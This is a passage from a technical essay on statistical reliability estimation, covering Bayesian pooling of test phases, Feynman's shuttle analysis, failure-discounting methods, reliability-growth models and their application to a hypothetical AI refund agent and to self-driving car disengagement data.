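The combined estimates come from a Bayesian model with one link between the phases. The miles to an abort follow a Weibull distribution, which extends the exponential by letting the failure rate rise or fall as the miles accumulate. Each variant *j* has its own scale *η*ⱼ, which sets how far it typically travels between aborts:

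developmental miles to an abort ~ Weibull(*η*ⱼ, *β*)

operational miles to an abort ~ Weibull(*δη*ⱼ, *β*)

The shape *β* is the same for every variant in both kinds of testing, and every variant has the same shift *δ*. If *δ* is 0.8, every variant averages 80% as many miles between aborts in operational testing as in developmental testing. The variants' scales also come from a common distribution, so each variant's estimate uses data from the others. This makes it possible to estimate reliability for the medical vehicle, which had no aborts and no developmental miles.

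Dickinson and colleagues estimated *δ* at 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 1.26. The estimate suggests that reliability dropped between the phases, but the interval doesn't rule out an improvement.

Combining the phases helped most where operational failures were rare. The interval became about 80 times narrower for the commander's vehicle, 28 times for the fire support vehicle, and nearly seven times for the reconnaissance vehicle. The new estimate for the commander's vehicle is also far more believable. The operational test alone gave 8,494 miles between aborts, but that figure rests on a single abort, and no vehicle of that type drove much more than 2,000 miles in the test. In developmental testing the vehicle had averaged about 2,200 miles between aborts, and nobody had made a major change to it since.

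For the infantry carrier, the antitank vehicle and the engineer vehicle, however, the intervals became wider, because the two estimates use different distributions as well as different data. The operational-only column assumes an exponential distribution and the combined column a Weibull. Fitting an exponential version of the combined model to the totals in the table gives the infantry carrier about 930 miles between aborts, with an interval from roughly 700 to 1,240, slightly narrower than the operational-only interval. So most of the carrier's rise from 857 to 1,302 miles comes from the Weibull distribution, not the developmental data. Using the Weibull also moves the combined estimate from just below the Army's 1,000-mile requirement to well above it.

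The Weibull model fits the data better. Its estimated shape is about 0.74, and a value below 1 means that aborts are most likely soon after a vehicle starts out or returns from repair. Because each vehicle drove few miles in the operational test, the model predicts that the vehicles would have gone longer between aborts if the test had continued. That may be right, but few vehicles drove far enough in the test to confirm it. The National Academies warned that a mixture of vehicles with different constant failure rates looks like one population with a falling rate, so the low shape value might partly reflect differences between vehicles that the model leaves out.

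The assumption of a single shift for all variants is also questionable. Between the two phases, aborts per mile rose about 2.5-fold for the engineer vehicle, halved for the mortar carrier and fell by three quarters for the commander's vehicle. If one ratio applied to all seven variants tested in both phases, chance would produce differences this large only about 6% of the time under the exponential model. The engineer vehicle had the worst operational record of all the variants, yet its combined estimate of 608 miles lies above the whole interval from its operational data.

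### A parameter for the drop

The Stryker model estimates the drop in reliability from developmental to operational testing using vehicles that went through both. Before operational testing starts, an assessor has to estimate the drop from earlier systems. Anderson examined a method by Donald Gaver and Patricia Jacobs that assumes the operational failure rate is always *K* times the developmental rate. To estimate *K*, the analyst divides the total operational failures of similar past systems by the number expected from their developmental failure rates.

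Anderson simulated ten such systems 1,000 times, with a true *K* of 4 and about four expected failures per system in each phase. The estimates of *K* averaged 4.04 but ranged from 1.9 to 7.7. In one worked example, combining the prediction for a new system with its own operational results cut the standard error by about a quarter. The simulation gave every system the same *K*, though Anderson acknowledged that the real ratio varies between systems. He didn't manage to complete a model that allowed for this.

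Wayne and Modarres (2014), in *Assessing reliability using developmental and operational test data*, include the drop in a Bayesian model as a scale parameter. They call it a nuisance parameter, meaning a quantity the analyst must account for but isn't trying to learn. The model produces a probability distribution for the system's reliability that includes the uncertainty about the drop. They say this will generally give narrower intervals than operational data alone and let programmes set lower design goals, because developers then need a smaller margin above the requirement to be fairly sure of passing.

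A scale parameter also limits how much developmental runs can contribute. Suppose that unlimited internal testing put the refund agent's failure rate at exactly 0.5%, and that earlier agents had failed two to four times as often with customers as in testing. The agent's failure rate with customers would then be between 1% and 2%, and only runs with customers, by this agent or similar ones, could narrow that range.

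The range of two to four is a prior, and an assessor who expects a small drop will get a favourable reliability estimate. The National Research Council therefore wants analysts to document where a prior came from, check that it is valid, and show how much the conclusion changes under a different prior.

### Feynman and the early failures of rockets

Early rocket flights often fail because of design errors that engineers later correct, so rocket programmes must also decide how to count these flights. The physicist Richard Feynman discusses this in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

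The range safety officer had studied all previous flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the shuttle's boosters. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 might be fairer for mature rockets, because the total included early flights that exposed design errors, which engineers then fixed. He thought special care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle used two boosters, which doubled the risk of a booster failure.

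He gave no calculation for the figure of 1 in 50, but it would follow if there were 500 early flights and 73 of them failed, leaving 48 failures in the other 2,400 flights. This calculation removes the early flights along with their failures. The strike-out method from the refund example would remove only the failures, giving 48 in 2,900, or about 1 in 60.

Leaving out early flights is justified when the question is about mature rockets and the early ones had a different design. Analysts should also set the dividing line by a rule that doesn't depend on the results, such as a fixed number of flights or a change of design. If they put the line just after the last bad failure, the remaining record will look good whatever the rocket's true reliability. For a new rocket's first launches, the early failures of older rockets are the most relevant part of the record. Challenger broke up on the shuttle's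 25th flight, and it is debatable whether the shuttle's boosters were mature by then.

The shuttle's main engines had failed seriously perhaps 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of test firings and flights, with 13 failures in the first half of that time and 3 in the second. If the failure rate had stayed constant, the chance of 3 or fewer of the 16 failures falling in the second half would have been about 1%, so the engines had very probably improved. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the whole record implies that an engine would fail seriously on about 1 in 31 missions, and the second half alone implies about 1 in 83.

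Feynman still allowed for some risk after problems had been solved, because some fixes might have missed the true cause and other faults might not yet have appeared. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise, or 1 in 500 per engine per mission, and added the risk from known but unsolved problems. NASA's management claimed a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 for the engines, and the manufacturer's engineers claimed 1 in 10,000. An independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable, which agrees with the second half of the test record.

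Managers also used history selectively. They rejected the rocket record as a guide to the shuttle because those flights had no crews, but cited the past success of crewed flights. Earlier shuttle flights had returned with eroded booster seals, and officials accepted those flights as evidence of safety because the vehicles had survived. The designers had never intended the seals to erode at all, and if officials had counted any erosion as a failure, each of those flights would have been a failure.

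### Discounting a failure after a claimed fix

Some engineers keep every early run in the data but reduce the weight of a failure once they have fixed its cause. Fragola and Booth (1989), in *Current Launch Vehicle Reliability Practice and Data Base Assessment*, a study for the US Air Force, describe a method of this kind by David Lloyd. A failure counts fully until the engineers have made a fix and tested it successfully. After *n* successful tests of the fix, it counts as

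*f* = 1 − (1 − *γ*)^(1/*n*)

Each failure counts as an upper bound on the chance that its fault will recur on a test. This is the earlier bound for failure-free runs, at a confidence level *γ* that the analyst chooses. With *γ* at 90%, a failure counts as 0.90 after one success, 0.54 after three and 0.10 after 21. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these reduced values divided by the total number of tests.

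Fragola and Booth apply the method to 25 tests of a solid rocket, five of which failed. In the third test, the rocket's case burned through. Engineers added internal protection, and the fault never came back. In the eighth, the actuator that steers the thrust failed. Engineers fixed it and tested the fix successfully, but the actuator failed again in the eleventh test, and the method restored both actuator failures to full weight. Their weights began to fall again only after a second fix had passed a test, and tests that didn't use the actuator did not reduce them.

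The last two failures, in tests 16 and 17, were small departures from the performance specification. With the customer's approval, the engineers changed the specification, and the weight of both failures immediately dropped to zero. The method's final estimate of the success rate was 98.3%, compared with 80% for the raw count. It would have been 90.3% if the two failures had kept their full weight. The departures may well have been harmless, but that eight-point difference came entirely from changing the specification.

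The method's arithmetic is also too generous. After 21 successes, the upper limit on the probability of another burn-through is about 10% per test. The method counts this as a tenth of a failure and divides by 25 tests, which adds only 0.4 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. So the 98.3% estimate is not cautious, even though it is built from cautious limits. Fragola and Booth say that the confidence level behind the final figure is unclear and that the choice of *γ* is hard to justify. A simpler check counts only the 13 tests since the second actuator fix. Even if the specification change is fair and all 13 count as successes, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 21%.

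Lloyd's method at least requires a successful test before it gives any credit, whereas the strike-out method gives full credit as soon as the team announces a repair. The National Research Council rejects that practice. It says reports of planned improvements are not enough to move a system on to operational testing, and suggests requiring tests of the whole system to measure the improvements' effect. It also wants a documented explanation, open to review, for any failure that analysts remove from the data.

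Changing the definition of failure can have the same effect as claiming a fix. Feynman gives the example of cracked turbine blades in the fuel pumps of the shuttle's main engines. US civil aviation rules treated a cracked blade as a failure. NASA came to count a blade as failed only if it had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that the new rule might be safe if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but only three engines had run for long with cracked blades.

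Even a fair test of a fix may show very little if the fault was rare. Suppose the refund agent mishandles one kind of request that makes up 1% of its work, and the developers retrain it and then see 20 clean runs. Lloyd's formula would count each old failure as 0.11 of a failure, although there would be an 82% chance of seeing 20 clean runs even if the retraining had changed nothing. The developers would need about 300 ordinary requests without a failure to have good evidence that the fault had become rarer. If the old version reliably fails on the requests that exposed the fault, they can learn much more from far fewer runs by testing the new version on those requests and on new ones of the same kind that it didn't see in training.

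## How do reliability-growth models use early failures?

Reliability-growth models keep every failure at full weight and estimate how quickly failures are becoming rarer. Lloyd's method instead reduces the weight of old failures one at a time, as engineers test each fix. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth Models* (2015) cites simulations in which Lloyd's method greatly overestimated reliability, especially when the system was improving only modestly.

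These models use early runs to help establish a trend, not as samples of the final system. Version A's 20 failures count only as evidence of the initial failure rate.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, contrasts using the failure trend with steady-state estimation, which uses only runs of the version that will be delivered. Using the trend provides more data but requires more assumptions. One is that the way the team finds and repairs faults does not change abruptly, as it might if new people took over the debugging or the developers added new functions. Another is that the last repair did not make the system worse.

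### From Duane's line to Crow's model

Duane (1964), in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, reported that several different machines had improved at very similar rates during development. According to Britain's Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS), his data covered five types of system, including hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine.

Let *N*(*t*) be the number of failures in the first *t* hours or runs of testing. Dividing by *t* gives the cumulative failure rate, which is the same as the pooled rate. Duane plotted this rate against *t* with both axes on logarithmic scales, and the points fell roughly along a straight line sloping downwards:

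ln(*N*(*t*)/*t*) = ln *λ* − *α* ln *t*

Taking exponentials of both sides gives *N*(*t*)/*t* = *λt*⁻ᵅ. Multiplying by *t*, and writing *β* for 1 − *α*, gives the number of failures:

*N*(*t*) = *λt*ᵝ

The current failure rate is the slope of this curve:

*λβt*ᵝ⁻¹ = *β* × *N*(*t*)/*t*

The current failure rate is therefore the pooled rate multiplied by *β*. If *β* is 1, failures arrive at a steady rate and pooling is correct. If *β* is below 1, the system is improving; at 0.5, for example, the current rate is half the pooled rate. If *β* is above 1, the system is getting worse.

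Duane's line doesn't account for chance. In 1974 the statistician Larry Crow accounted for it by treating the failures as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that happen at random times, with a rate that changes as testing goes on. The number of failures between times *t*₁ and *t*₂ then follows a Poisson distribution with mean *λ*(*t*₂ᵝ − *t*₁ᵝ), and the counts in separate intervals are independent. With this model, an analyst can find the values of *λ* and *β* that make the observed failures most probable (the maximum likelihood estimates) and calculate how uncertain those estimates are.

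The Department of Defense gives the example of an aircraft that failed 49 times in its first 100 flight hours, with 13, 16, 5, 8 and 7 failures in successive 20-hour periods. Pooling all 100 hours gives 0.49 failures per hour, and the last period alone gives 0.35. Crow's model estimates *β* at 0.753 and the failure rate in the last period at 0.38 per hour. That estimate is close to the period's raw rate but uses all 49 failures instead of 7.

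### Fitting the refund agent

The refund agent's record has 20 failures in runs 1 to 400 (version A), 6 in runs 401 to 1,000 (version B) and none in runs 1,001 to 1,300 (version C). Under Crow's model, given that a failure occurred somewhere in the 1,300 runs, it fell among the runs of A, B or C with these probabilities:

*q*(A) = (400/1300)ᵝ

*q*(B) = (1000/1300)ᵝ − (400/1300)ᵝ

*q*(C) = 1 − (1000/1300)ᵝ

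The best estimate of *β* maximises 20 ln *q*(A) + 6 ln *q*(B). This sum peaks at −15.7 when *β* is about 0.216. It is −17.1 when *β* is 0.1 or 0.4, and −28.2 when *β* is 1. Setting the expected total equal to 26 then gives a scale *λ* of 26/1300ᵝ, or about 5.5.

The current failure rate is then 0.216 × 26/1,300, or about 0.43%, compared with 2.0% from pooling. The model fits the three versions as follows:

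| Version | Runs | Observed failures | Fitted failures | Fitted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20 | 20.2 | 5.0% |
| B | 600 | 6 | 4.4 | 0.73% |
| C | 300 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.48% |

The fitted rate for C is slightly higher than 0.43% because it is an average over C's 300 runs, while 0.43% is the rate at the end of those runs.

The evidence for improvement is very strong, since the observed split of failures is more than 200,000 times as probable with *β* at 0.216 as with no reliability growth. The current failure rate is much less certain, with an approximate 95% likelihood-based interval of 0.16% to 0.97%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is about 0.86%, compared with 1.0% from C's runs alone. Including the thousand runs of A and B therefore lowers the upper bound by only about a seventh, and even that reduction depends on the assumption that the failure rate follows a power law.

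There is too little data to test that assumption. The Department of Defense requires at least three intervals, two of them with failures, to fit the model to grouped data, and the refund agent's data barely meet that requirement. The usual test of fit needs about five expected failures in each group. To reach that number, we would have to combine versions B and C, which would leave two groups and two fitted parameters, so the model would match any data.

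The department's example of a system tested in separate configurations has similar limits. Four successive versions failed in 5 of 14 trials, 3 of 19, 4 of 15 and 4 of 20. The fitted failure rates fall smoothly from 33% to 19%, although the raw rates for the last three versions (16%, 27% and 20%) show no clear improvement. The handbook's figures imply a 95% upper bound of 25% for the last version. However, the handbook's formula calls for the number of failures (16), and the figures match it only if the number of trials (68) is used instead. With 16, the bound is 34%. The last version's 20 trials alone give a bound of 40%, so the growth model lowers the bound, but by less than the published figure implies.

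### A smooth curve for a system that changes in steps

The refund agent's failure rate could change only when the developers replaced one version with another, but Crow's curve falls continuously. According to the fitted curve, version A's failure rate fell from about 20% at its tenth run to 1.1% at its 400th, although nobody changed version A during those runs. The curve also predicts 5.5 failures in the first run, which can fail only once. Averaging the curve over each version's runs, as in the table, hides these problems, but the averages still depend on the assumption that the failure rate falls continuously.

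The estimate also depends on how many times the team runs each version. If the team had run A 4,000 times and seen 200 failures, A's observed rate would still be 5% and the records of B and C would be the same, but the estimate of the current failure rate would rise from 0.43% to 0.61%. Extra runs of the worst version shouldn't affect the estimate for C at all, though here they at least don't make the product look safer, as they do when a team strikes out old failures.

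The smooth curve is more reasonable when engineers make many small repairs during a test. The Department of Defense calls this test-fix-test and normally fits the curve within a single phase of testing. It warns that the model won't fit if repairs cause large jumps in reliability, as they can when engineers delay them until the end of a phase. The National Research Council cites a later model by Sen and Bhattacharyya that keeps Duane's learning pattern but has reliability improve only when the design changes.

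The choice of curve can change the prediction considerably. Jaaskelainen (1982) showed that if the failure rate falls by the same ratio from each test to the next, the points on Duane's plot form a curve rather than a straight line. If the refund agent's failure rate dropped fivefold a second time, C's failure rate would be 0.2%, whereas a power law fitted to A and B alone predicts 0.68%, and two points aren't enough to tell which pattern is right.

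Both curves also assume that test conditions stay the same. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test and repair in the cold, then test in the heat. It may fail more often in the heat even though it has fewer faults. For the refund agent, giving C an easier set of requests would look like reliability growth.

### What software models assume about faults

Crow's model describes the failure rate without explaining why it falls. Several software reliability models start from the faults in a program, and their forecasts depend on their assumptions about those faults.

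Jelinski and Moranda's 1972 model assumes that a program starts with a fixed number of faults, *M*, and that each contributes the same amount, *φ*, to the failure rate. It also assumes that every failure leads to a repair that removes one fault and adds none. After *i* repairs, the failure rate is (*M* − *i*)*φ*, so it falls by *φ* with each repair and reaches zero after *M* repairs.

Musa and Okumoto (1984) assumed that early repairs reduce the failure rate most because the faults that cause the most failures usually show up first. In their model, the failure rate after *i* expected failures is *r*₀e^(−*θi*), where *r*₀ is the starting rate and *θ* sets how fast the rate falls. Each failure and its repair reduce the remaining rate by about the same percentage, so the rate never reaches zero.

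The two models can give similar estimates for a long time before they diverge. Suppose a program starts with 10 failures per 1,000 hours. One analyst uses Jelinski and Moranda's model with 100 faults, and another uses Musa and Okumoto's, with each repair lowering the failure rate by about 1%.

| Repairs so far | Jelinski and Moranda: failures per 1,000 hours | Musa and Okumoto: failures per 1,000 hours |
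|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.7 |

After 20 repairs, the two models predict failure rates of 8.0 and 8.2, which are too close to tell apart with any realistic amount of data. Yet after 80 more repairs, one model predicts a failure rate of zero, while the other predicts that more than a third of the original rate will remain.

Data on large IBM systems, which Littlewood reproduces from a 1984 study by Edward Adams, are strong evidence against the assumption that all faults cause failures equally often. Adams sorted faults by how often each would cause a failure if nobody repaired it. In one product, 34% of the faults were in the rarest class, where each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of running. Only 0.7% were in the most frequent class, where each would cause a failure about once in 19 months. Multiplying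 each class's share of the faults by its failure rate shows that the most frequent class would cause about 42% of the failures and the rarest class less than 1%. Repairing a few common faults would therefore greatly improve the product, while repairing hundreds of rare ones might make no visible difference.

Littlewood and Verrall (1973) dropped the assumption that every repair works. They treated the failure rate after each repair as a random draw from a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive quantities. The distribution shifts towards lower rates as repairs accumulate, so a repair helps on average but may make the program less reliable. In the simplest version, which uses an exponential distribution, a repair that lowers the average rate by 9% still has a 48% chance of raising the actual rate. The model is more realistic than one that assumes perfect repair, but it doesn't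 identify which repairs did harm.

### The rate now and the rate after planned fixes

A growth model can estimate a system's failure rate at the end of testing. Once repairs stop, the model holds that rate constant, because using an unchanged system doesn't improve it. Extending the curve past that point is a forecast about future development, and the Department of Defense allows it only if test conditions and repair effort stay the same.

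A projection estimates how often the system will fail once engineers install the repairs they have postponed. This estimate requires a fix effectiveness factor, the fraction by which a repair cuts the failure rate of the fault it addresses. In past US military programmes, the average factor was about 0.70, and programme averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.85.

Suppose the refund team had projected the failure rate of C from B's six failures in 600 runs, assuming 70% effective repairs. The obvious calculation multiplies B's rate of 1% by 0.3 and gives 0.3%. This ignores faults that haven't yet appeared, and the National Research Council warns that leaving them out makes projections too optimistic. A projection method that Crow published in 1983 adds a correction for them. If the team repairs every fault it has seen, with effectiveness *d*, the projected rate is

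(1 − *d*)*r* + *dh*

where *r* is the observed failure rate and *h* is the rate at which new faults are still appearing at the end of the test.

If one fault caused all six of B's failures, *h* is probably small and the projection is close to 0.3%. If six different faults caused them and new ones were still appearing at a steady pace, *h* is 1% and the projection is 0.3% + 0.7% = 1%, which is no improvement. B then probably has many more rare faults, and the team has repaired only the few that caused failures. The formula also works for the imaginary system with 5,000 equal faults, which had 20 failures from 20 different faults in 400 runs. With perfect repairs, the projection is 5%, close to the true figure of 4.98%.

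Repairs can reduce the failure rate only to a certain limit, even if the team finds every fault it intends to repair. The Department of Defense calls this limit the growth potential. If the repairs address faults behind 95% of the failure rate and are 70% effective, the remaining rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.70, or about a third of the original. If they are 84% effective, the remaining rate is a fifth of the original. The projection therefore depends heavily on the estimate of repair effectiveness, which usually comes from expert judgement. For this reason, the National Research Council gives little credence to a projection that a system will meet its requirement when its test results fall clearly short.

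### Checking and recalibrating forecasts

No growth model is accurate for every program, and Littlewood says the best one can't be chosen in advance. But each new failure can be used to check earlier forecasts. In the 1980s and 1990s, Littlewood and his colleagues developed ways to use these checks.

Before each failure, the model gives a probability distribution for the time until it happens. When the failure happens, the analyst records the probability that the model had given to a failure by that time. If the forecasts are accurate, these probabilities will be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth of them below 0.1. If 30% of them are below 0.1, failures are arriving sooner than the model predicts.

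Recalibration uses past forecast errors to correct the next forecast. Suppose the model gives a 10% chance of a failure within the next 50 hours. If 30% of the earlier recorded probabilities were at or below 0.1, the analyst changes the forecast to 30%. In general, if *F*(*t*) is the model's probability of a failure by time *t*, the corrected probability is *G*(*F*(*t*)), where *G*(*u*) is the share of earlier recorded probabilities at or below *u*. The analyst uses only failures that came before the forecast, so the corrected forecasts can also be tested fairly.

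To compare two models, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each assigned to the observed outcomes, then compares the products. The refund agent allows one such comparison. The power law fitted to A and B predicts 2.0 failures in C's 300 runs, which implies a 13% chance of the observed result, no failures. A second fivefold drop in the failure rate implies a 55% chance. The observed result is therefore about four times as likely under the fivefold drop, but a single comparison is weak evidence, and one forecast is far too few for recalibration.

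Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought such checks made accurate predictions possible for many programs, provided that the tests resembled real use. The National Research Council was less confident about weapons programmes. It accepted growth models for planning tests and, if their assumptions held, for tracking current reliability. It didn't support using them to predict future reliability without comprehensive validation, which it expected would usually show that the predictions were inaccurate beyond the very near future. The two views are partly compatible, because recalibration works best when failures are frequent and the forecast is for the next one, whereas a programme manager may want to know the failure rate after another year of redesign.

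### The limit on claims of very high reliability

Growth models need failure data, and a very reliable system produces hardly any. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate the problem with a military command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running time, a growth model's estimate of the average time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, the estimate was 1,054 seconds. It had increased less than fourfold while running time increased nearly twelvefold.

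If the same power-law trend continued, the system would need about two years of testing to average 10 hours between failures, and about 12,000 years to average 1,000 hours. These figures extrapolate far beyond the data, but they show how slowly debugging improves reliability. As the program improves, it fails less often, so the team finds fewer faults, and the faults it does find tend to matter less.

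The trend may also stop. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that the reliability of some large systems levels off after a long history of repairs, because a repair becomes as likely to add a fault as to remove one. But Crow's curve keeps falling towards zero if *β* is below 1.

At any level of reliability, there is no limit to how much harm the latest repair could have done, and earlier failures don't show whether it did any. A record of successful repairs helps only a little, since a team whose last 50 repairs all worked might still have a 2% chance of getting the next one wrong. For safety-critical software, Littlewood's cautious answer is to treat the repaired program as new and count only its failure-free running since the repair. For the refund agent, that means counting only C's 300 runs.

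Running without failures doesn't support very strong reliability claims either. Showing with 99% confidence that a system fails less than once per 10,000 demands takes about 46,000 demands without a failure. The requirement for civil aircraft is much stricter, at less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. That isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

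Littlewood and Strigini calculated what an assessor could conclude about such a system with no useful prior information. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

The system therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. An assessor would need to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, before expecting even odds that the system will survive another billion.

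A strong prior could shorten the test, but then the prior would supply nearly all the confidence. Suppose an assessor wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. A simple prior that works like failure-free experience must then be worth 999,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a good development process or experience with similar programs could justify such a strong belief, because nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two programs were.

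## Do growth models predict the failures of learned systems?

Engineers developed growth models for machines and conventional programs, where a repair usually changes a known part. If a program miscalculates refunds on leap days, a programmer edits a few lines, and requests that never reach those lines run as before. Retraining a learned system changes weights that it also uses for every other request, so training the refund agent on gift cards can change how it handles damaged parcels. Retraining can also bring back a failure that earlier training had removed. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when it is severe.

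Pan and colleagues count retraining, revised policies and tighter gates (checks that can block an action) as repairs, but these differ a good deal. A gate written in ordinary code is close to a conventional repair. A gate that blocks every refund larger than the purchase price, for example, can cause a new failure only by blocking a refund that the policy allows, and developers can search old requests for such cases. They cannot similarly narrow down the new failures that retraining might cause.

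### How retraining can stop reliability growth

Suppose a version fails with probability *p*. Retraining fixes a share *d* of the cases it got wrong and breaks a share *b* of the cases it got right. The next version's failure probability is

*p*′ = (1 − *d*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*)

If each round fixes 90% of the failures (*d*) and breaks 0.5% of the successes (*b*), a 5% failure rate falls to 0.98% after one round, 0.59% after two and 0.56% after three. With more rounds, it approaches *b*/(*b* + *d*), or about 0.55%.

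The first two rates almost match those of versions A and B of the refund agent. A team that had seen only those two might expect another fivefold drop, to 0.2%, but the third version would fail in 0.59% of runs, about three times as often. Version C's 300 runs without a failure wouldn't show which rate was right, because a version that fails in 0.59% of runs has a 17% chance of the same record.

Reliability stops growing because, as a system improves, each round has fewer failures to fix and more successes it could break. When a version fails in 5% of runs, a round that fixes 90% of the failures does net harm only if it breaks more than 4.7% of the successes. When a version fails in 0.1% of runs, breaking 0.09% of the successes cancels the gain from fixing 90% of the failures.

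This contradicts several assumptions of growth models. Jelinski and Moranda's model assumes that repairs add no faults, and projections assume that a repair affects only the fault it addresses. In Crow's model and in Musa and Okumoto's, the failure rate keeps falling towards zero as long as there is any reliability growth. Littlewood and Verrall's model allows for harmful repairs but assumes that repairs help on average.

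A model with false assumptions may still forecast well, and the only way to find out is to compare its forecasts with what happened. Self-driving cars are the best-documented case. California requires companies that test them on its public roads to report their mileage and disengagements (exits from autonomous mode).

### Forecasting Waymo's next disengagement

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted eight growth models to 528 Waymo disengagements from a 51-month period in which the company kept updating its software. After each disengagement, the models forecast the median distance to the next one, meaning the distance the cars had an even chance of exceeding.

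Most of the models were biased. Goel and Okumoto's was too optimistic, Littlewood and Verrall's was too pessimistic, and Musa and Okumoto's was the best calibrated. Recalibration, which corrects each forecast using the errors of earlier ones, removed much of the bias from most models and brought their forecasts closer together. After the 400th disengagement, four of the five models the paper compares in detail were about equally accurate, and Goel and Okumoto's was less accurate. Those four predicted a median distance of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

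The paper plots its accuracy results without giving an overall error figure, but its forecast can be roughly checked against Waymo's average. If disengagements occur at random at a steady rate, the forecast median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles corresponds to an average of about 10,000 to 11,500. Waymo's cars averaged about 12,100 miles per disengagement from December 2017 to November 2019, which partly overlaps the study period. The forecast was therefore about right, or slightly pessimistic.

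This test is easier than it looks because Waymo had reported only monthly totals. Zhao and colleagues placed the disengagements at random points within each month, and repeated this to see whether the placement mattered. The random placement removed any real clustering within a month, such as a run of failures in the week after a bad update. The calibration results therefore show that the recalibrated models could follow the general level of the failure rate, but not whether they could cope with individual updates.

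### Four fleets over two years

From December 2017, companies gave the date of each disengagement and identified the car. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) used these records to model disengagements in 482 cars belonging to Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox, adjusting for how far each car drove. It found almost no evidence that some cars in a fleet were more prone to disengage than others. Similar rates within a fleet are plausible if its cars share their software. But Waymo's cars averaged fewer than two disengagements each, and Cruise had about one for every two cars, so the test could easily have missed moderate differences.

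They compared three standard growth curves using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower, and so better, for curves that fit closely with few parameters. A Gompertz curve did best for Waymo and Cruise, and a Weibull curve did best for Pony AI. Musa and Okumoto's curve did best for Zoox, but its estimated growth was zero, which means the failure rate was constant.

The choice of curve matters a great deal for long forecasts. The Gompertz and Weibull curves limit the total number of disengagements, so a car that followed either one would eventually stop disengaging. The Musa–Okumoto curve has no such limit. But for Waymo, the Gompertz and Musa–Okumoto scores differ by only 0.08, so two years of driving gave no reason to prefer one curve to the other.

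Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same two years in September 2026 with a simpler model, in which each company's rate per mile changes by the same factor every month. The table shows that factor, with an approximate 95% interval calculated from their standard errors. The fourth column shows how much the monthly counts varied compared with what would be expected if events were independent. The last column shows how much a flexible curve made of joined pieces improved on the AIC of the best standard curve in Hong and colleagues' analysis.

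| Company | Monthly factor | 95% interval | Variance ratio | AIC gain from flexible curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.979 | 0.95–1.01 | 2.03 | 13.5 |
| Cruise | 0.930 | 0.91–0.95 | 1.09 | 1.3 |
| Pony AI | 0.864 | 0.80–0.94 | 2.99 | 19.0 |
| Zoox | 1.008 | 0.96–1.05 | 1.12 | −1.1 |

Cruise's factor implies a 58% fall in disengagements per mile over a year, and Pony AI's implies an 83% fall. Waymo's rate appears to decline slightly if the months are treated as independent, but the decline is no longer clear after correcting for the extra variance. For Waymo, Pan and colleagues recommend further monitoring rather than claiming progress.

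A system may have improved even if its trend is unclear. Waymo's interval runs from a yearly fall of nearly half to a rise of about 13%. Zoox's is wider, from a fall of about a third to a near doubling.

Pony AI's steep decline may also overstate its improvement. In roughly the first 200 days, all of its disengagements came from two cars that drove very little. If those cars had harder routes or more cautious drivers than the later cars, part of the apparent growth came from that difference.

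The last two columns of the table come from separate analyses, but their results agree. Waymo and Pony AI had the most extra variance, and they were also the two companies for which the flexible curve did much better than any standard one. Their rates seem to have risen and fallen in ways a smooth growth curve can't fit. Updates that sometimes made the software worse would produce this pattern, particularly since each update changes every car in the fleet at once. New routes or test drivers would also produce it, and the public records don't include the software versions that might help distinguish these explanations.

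### What a falling disengagement rate leaves out

Hong and colleagues treat the disengagement rate as a proxy for the reliability of a car's AI system. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses the same proxy to work out how much road testing a company needs. Zhao, Salako and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote the 2019 forecasting study, accept trends in this rate for planning tests but object to using them as evidence of safety (*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020).

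Their main objection is that a disengagement records a decision, which can be wrong. Either the car detects a problem and hands over control, or the driver takes over unprompted. A nervous driver may intervene when the car would have coped, and a dangerous moment may pass unnoticed because luck prevented a crash.

These errors would matter less if they stayed constant, but human supervision changes as the car improves. Drivers who rarely need to intervene may pay less attention and trust the car more. Suppose a car's dangerous mistakes fall from 10 to 8 per 10,000 miles, while the share that its driver catches falls from 90% to 60%. Disengagements drop from 9 to 4.8, which looks like rapid reliability growth, but uncaught mistakes rise from 1 to 3.2. Similarly, an automatic safety monitor that caught nearly all of the old model's mistakes may catch a smaller share of the new one's. A company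 can also lower its disengagement rate by discouraging drivers from taking over.

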